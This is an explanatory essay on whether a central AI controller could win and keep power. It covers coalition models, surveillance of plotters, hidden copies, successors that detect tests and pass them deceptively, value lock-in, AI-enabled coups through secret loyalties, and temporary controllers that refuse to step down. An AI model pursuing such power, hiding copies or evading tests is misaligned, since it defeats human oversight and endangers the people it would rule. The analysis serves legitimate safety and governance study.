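An agent may also accept losing some decisions if it can expect to win others. Suppose one group holds 60% of the weight, another holds 40%, and they want opposite things in 100 equally important cases. If the controller adds up the weights each time, the larger group wins every case. If it draws lots in proportion to the weights, the smaller group wins about 40 cases, so it has much more reason to accept the lottery. If the groups cared most about different cases, the controller would do better still by letting each group win the cases it cared about most.

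An exemption is enough for some dissenters. If an agent refuses to lie but doesn't mind others lying, the controller can have a different agent do the bluffing. This won't satisfy an agent that wants nobody to lie. The controller then has to overrule either that agent or the ones that want to lie, and it may have nothing to offer the side it overrules.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people had reason to accept a ruler with nearly unlimited power, because without one they would live in a war of all against all. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, simulated this situation with agents running on the old GPT-3.5 model. In the standard version, nine agents each started with some land and a little food, and could farm, trade, rob or give things away. An agent facing a robber could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior and was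 supposed to protect it from other agents.

In all four runs of the standard version, every agent eventually came under a single ruler. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39% of actions before there was a single ruler to 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74%, and trade from 13% to 23%.

The rules of the simulation made this outcome likely. An agent that conceded could never leave its superior, and if the superior later conceded to another agent, all its subordinates went with it. Groups could therefore merge but never split. Subordinates also couldn't refuse when their superior robbed them, which helps explain why resisted robberies fell from 31% of actions to 1%. Dai and colleagues compared earlier days with later ones in the same runs, so the agents' growing experience may also account for some of the change.

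The agents differed in strength and aggressiveness, but their prompts described all of them as self-interested, so none had to accept a ruler whose ethics it opposed. Whether and how quickly they submitted also depended on how the researchers ran the model. When agents could remember only their most recent experience, a single ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge, compared with 21 days in one standard run. When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely responses, the agents did nothing but rob and resist.

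## Would central control last?

Central control could last a very long time, but only if the controller stays stronger than its opponents and its own parts keep serving its goals. Agents it has never controlled could threaten it, and so could agents it directs if they combine against it. Its own copies, subordinates and successors could also stop serving its goals, and its strength would be little help against them because the controller exercises that strength through them.

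### When weaker agents combine

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models groups whose members can't make binding promises. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can permanently remove the others, with no loss to themselves. Those who remain share everything in proportion to their power, but all members know from the start that those who remain can then remove one another in the same way.

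Suppose three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could together remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to join, and all three remain.

If a controller with a power of 10 is added, agents 3, 4 and 5 can remove it because their combined power is 12. Each is safe afterwards because none outweighs the other two. The controller can't save itself by recruiting some of them, because it could remove its recruits next. If it and agent 3 removed the other two, it would outweigh agent 3 by 10 to 3. Even if it recruited both agent 4 and agent 5, it would outweigh them by 10 to 9. None of the three can safely join it, so they remove the controller even though it is the strongest agent.

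A controller with a power of 13 would outweigh its three opponents combined, so they couldn't remove it. With a power of 10, it can survive if it disables one opponent before they act, since losing even the weakest would leave the other two with a combined power of only 9. That makes surveillance very valuable. If the plotters have to exchange ten messages and the controller has a 10% chance of intercepting each one, it will discover the plot about 65% of the time.

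In this model, an agent can gain by becoming weaker. If the controller cut its power from 10 to 2, agents 3 and 4 would do best to join it and remove agent 5. The three would have a combined power of 9 against 5, none of them would outweigh the other two, and each would get a larger share than in any other safe group. The controller would end up with two-ninths of everything instead of nothing. But an AI system might have trouble proving that it had disarmed and kept no hidden copies.

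A successful revolt may not end one-agent rule either. If agent 3 later broke down, agent 5 would remove agent 4 and rule alone. Such purges would probably happen less often than the model predicts, because in the model the stronger side always wins and fighting destroys nothing.

### Promises to allies

Binding promises could help the controller by making its offers to other agents credible. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, agents that sign an agreement act as a single player afterward, and the agreement fixes each member's share of the gains. Under that assumption, the controller with a power of 10 could sign a pact with agent 3, and their combined 13 would outweigh the other two agents' 9. It could offer agent 3 a third of everything, compared with the quarter agent 3 would get by joining the revolt. The other two could raise their own offer, so the result would depend on the bidding.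 *Does the grand coalition form?* also suggests that letting members renegotiate their shares after signing would materially change its results.

According to *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), supporters have little reason to trust a ruler who can break promises without punishment. A ruler can therefore attract more support by creating a court or council through which supporters could remove him. An AI controller that needed allies might accept limits on its power for the same reason.

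*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) examines which voting rules would never approve their own replacement. Under one set of assumptions, these are dictatorship, majority voting among three members, and "quasi-dictatorship", in which nothing passes unless one particular member and at least one of its partners agree. All three give power to a few members. The result covers only changes made by voting, so it doesn't rule out a member seizing power by force.

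### Copies, subordinates and successors

A controller that directs thousands of agents can't make every decision in one place, so it has to delegate. This creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which whoever carries out an order may want something different from whoever gave it, and may know things the other doesn't.

For human autocrats, most of the danger comes from government insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys how rulers respond to both threats. Many choose officials for loyalty over competence, and restrict the media even though this makes their officials less efficient. Suppose control is worth 100 to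 a ruler, and a brilliant general would add 4 but also bring a 5% chance of losing everything in a coup. The expected loss is then about 5, so the ruler is better off with a mediocre general.

An AI controller could try to avoid this choice by delegating only to copies of itself. Copies that all want the same outcome have no reason to overthrow one another, which would be an advantage over human governments. But they could fight if each wanted to be in charge, as with the identical copies that each want to be the one that helps the user. They could also diverge as they learned from different work. An attack that works on one copy may also work on all of them, so central control would have a single point of failure even if it ran on computers all over the world.

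Foresight Institute lists several ways for a principal to manage an agent: select it carefully, inspect how it works, limit what it can do, explain the request, reward cooperation and monitor the effects. Each method has gaps, but another can help fill them. For example, limits on access may still allow some harmful acts, but rewards for good behaviour can make those acts less tempting. A controller might inspect its subordinates' code more easily than a king could read his ministers' minds, but only if it could understand neural networks much better than people can today.

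The controller must also decide whether to build successors. Without them, outsiders may overtake it, but each new version may have slightly different values, which researchers call value drift. Suppose the controller accepts any new version that disagrees with the previous one on at most 1% of decisions. After 50 versions, the latest could disagree with the original on half of them. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this gradual change, but the original might not understand decisions about technologies invented after its training.

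Tests can also miss rare failures. A successor that would turn against the controller in one situation out of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 10,000 situations chosen at random. If it can tell when it is being tested, it may pass every time.

### How small risks add up

Even a tiny chance of failure matters over a long enough time. If control has a 0.1% chance of failing in each period, its chance of surviving 1,000 periods is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1%. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the controller would have to keep the risk of failure down to about one in ten million a year.

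It could do this with error correction. Suppose the controller runs several copies, follows the majority, and repairs any faulty copy before the next period. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing per period and the failures are independent, these are the controller's chances of survival.

| Arrangement | After 1,000 periods | After 1,000,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 37% | Practically zero |
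| Three copies | 99.7% | 5% |
| Five copies | 99.999% | 99% |

On average, control would last about 1,000 periods with one copy, about 330,000 with three and about 100 million with five. But if one failure in ten comes from a flaw that all the copies share, the controller's risk of failure is at least 0.01% per period, however many copies it runs. Its chance of surviving is then at most about 90% over 1,000 periods and at most 37% over 10,000.

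The risk could also fall over time, as the controller removed its rivals and fixed its weaknesses. If the risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, control would have about an 82% chance of never failing. Imperfect control could therefore last forever, but only if the risk kept falling quickly.

### Could values last for millions of years?

*Here Are The Pathways* defines "lock-in" as some feature of the world staying stable for centuries or longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in technologically feasible. They think AGI could perfectly preserve detailed descriptions of many kinds of values, and that institutions built on AGI could then competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

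Human institutions change partly because their members die and the people who replace them read the old rules differently. An AI institution could store exact copies of its founding values in many places and compare them regularly, so one damaged copy wouldn't matter. If a system's values were too entangled with the rest of its mind to store separately, the institution could store the whole system. If a dispute arose about what the founders wanted, the institution could restart the original system and ask it. The institution would also need enough power to defeat any challenger. Finnveden and colleagues argue that all this is possible, but they don't claim that anyone will do it or that the values would be good.

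The argument is strongest for storage. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* describes threshold theorems, mathematical results showing that if each component of a computer makes errors at a rate below some threshold, a moderate amount of extra work can push the overall error rate extremely close to zero. But the post adds that it is hard to say what counts as an error in something like a human mind. If an agent learns that fish feel more pain than it thought and starts treating them differently, its values may have drifted, or it may be applying its old values to a new fact, and comparing stored files won't show which.

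Restarting the original system helps only if that system gives consistent answers. Some of today's language models give contradictory moral answers when only the framing of a question changes. A perfect copy of such a model would have the same inconsistency, and whoever framed the questions would have a lot of influence over the answers. A more coherent system might not have this weakness.

The same post says that an AI could avoid errors "whenever it desired", which leaves open whether it would want to. A controller might decide to change its values, perhaps to make a deal with a rival. If its designers made such changes impossible, it couldn't correct any mistakes they had made in those values.

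Distance could also make values hard to preserve. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so getting an answer to a question would take over eight years. Colonies would have to act without waiting for orders, and could develop in different directions. A colony that carried the original values and could check itself against them might stay faithful without contact, but if it failed, nobody elsewhere could correct it quickly.

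A broader objection is that the effects of anything people do now will "wash out" over long enough periods. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) replies that several developments fairly likely within our lifetimes could have extremely persistent effects. Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and the ability to change oneself in lasting ways. MacAskill writes that he isn't very confident these events will occur. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, agrees with much of the book but disagrees with it about value lock-in.

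Nobody has tested any of this over even a century, since no AI system has existed in its present form for more than a few years. Storing values for a very long time looks much easier than interpreting them or defending the institution that holds them. Even a lock-in of a few centuries would matter enormously to the people living under it.

### Who gives the orders?

If a central system does what it is told, whoever gives it orders has control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state. Coups and dictatorships have always needed many people to cooperate. If a plan needs the help of 100 officials, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that none of them refuses is about 0.6%. If AI systems do the officials' work and obey every order, the plan no longer depends on the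 officials' cooperation.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would seem to serve everyone until the moment came to seize power.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

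Proposed defences include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties in those systems, and shared access to powerful systems so that no single group controls them. A central controller would make each defence more important, because a plotter would need to capture only one system. It would also make shared access harder to keep, because anyone who briefly gained sole command could use the system to lock the others out.

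Refusing unlawful orders is a useful safeguard, but it means the system must sometimes judge its commanders. If it judges badly, it may block a legitimate government. Requiring several people to approve its most dangerous actions would reduce the need for such judgment, as long as none of them could replace the others.

One commenter on the post added that a person who seized power through AI would have to trust the AI, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. A human coup could therefore make it much easier for a misaligned system to take over later. If the system stayed loyal, the regime could also outlast its leader. The deaths of dictators have given their subjects a chance of something better, but an AI system that went on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes would take that chance away.

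### One large failure or many small ones

A central controller might fail less often than many separate agents, but when it failed, everyone would suffer. Suppose a controller running the whole world has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, while 100 independent agents, each running one-hundredth of the world, would each have a 1% chance. On average, new failures would affect 0.1% of the world each year under the controller and 1% under the agents, so the controller looks ten times safer.

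Now suppose the controller's failure is permanent, because nobody is left who could correct it, while a failed agent's neighbours can repair its region in about ten years. With many agents, about 9% of the world is then in a failed state at any time, and that share never rises much. With a single controller, the world spends less time in a failed state on average over periods shorter than about 190 years, but more over longer periods. Over 1,000 years, the average is about 37% of the time.

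If people could repair the controller's failures just as quickly, only about 1% of the world would be in a failed state on average, and the controller would be better over any period. The comparison therefore depends much more on whether anyone could repair the controller's failures than on how often it failed.

The case for many agents weakens if they share flaws. If all 100 ran on one company's model and had the same 0.1% chance each year of failing permanently together, they would face the same risk of disaster as the controller, plus the risk of local failures. Xu and colleagues found that even groups combining models from several developers were less diverse than people, so having many agents doesn't guarantee independent failures. A war could also ruin every region at once, even if the agents fighting it had nothing in common. A central controller would prevent such a war for as long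 as it kept control, which is the best argument for having one.

### Limited and temporary powers

A controller could limit itself to stopping agents from building certain weapons, and leave their disputes to courts, markets and bargaining. Its mistakes would then do less damage, and the agents would have fewer reasons to rebel. Bostrom has suggested that even a singleton could strictly limit its own power, for example by enforcing a few treaty rules and doing nothing else.

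Foresight Institute favours giving each part of a system the least power it needs to do its job, an idea from computer security that it also sees in the US Constitution. It argues that designers should try to avoid the worst outcomes instead of building an ideal ruler, and that slower decisions are worth accepting. For example, a body with power to shut down dangerous agents might need approval from at least one of several independent partners. This would be a quasi-dictatorship, as *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* uses the term. The body couldn't act alone, but its partners would have to be different enough not to share its mistakes and strong enough that it couldn't ignore them.

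Central power could also be temporary. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that people might build a global "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, with wide surveillance powers. It would protect people from dangerous technologies and hold back other AI systems until the safety problems had been solved, then hand over control. The Roman republic is a partly encouraging precedent. For centuries it appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months, and they normally gave up their powers. But Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC and Caesar later took it for life, each with an army that his opponents couldn't defeat.

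An AI controller could also become too powerful for the other agents to remove. Suppose it starts with a power of 10 and the others have 12 between them, so they can still remove it if it refuses to step down. If its power grows by 10% a year and theirs stays the same, it will have 12.1 after two years. The others could enforce a one-year term, but a five-year term would depend on the controller's willingness to leave. To enforce a longer term, they would have to limit the controller's growth or keep pace with it. They would also have to avoid using the power they kept to fight one another, and preventing such fights might be why they wanted a controller.
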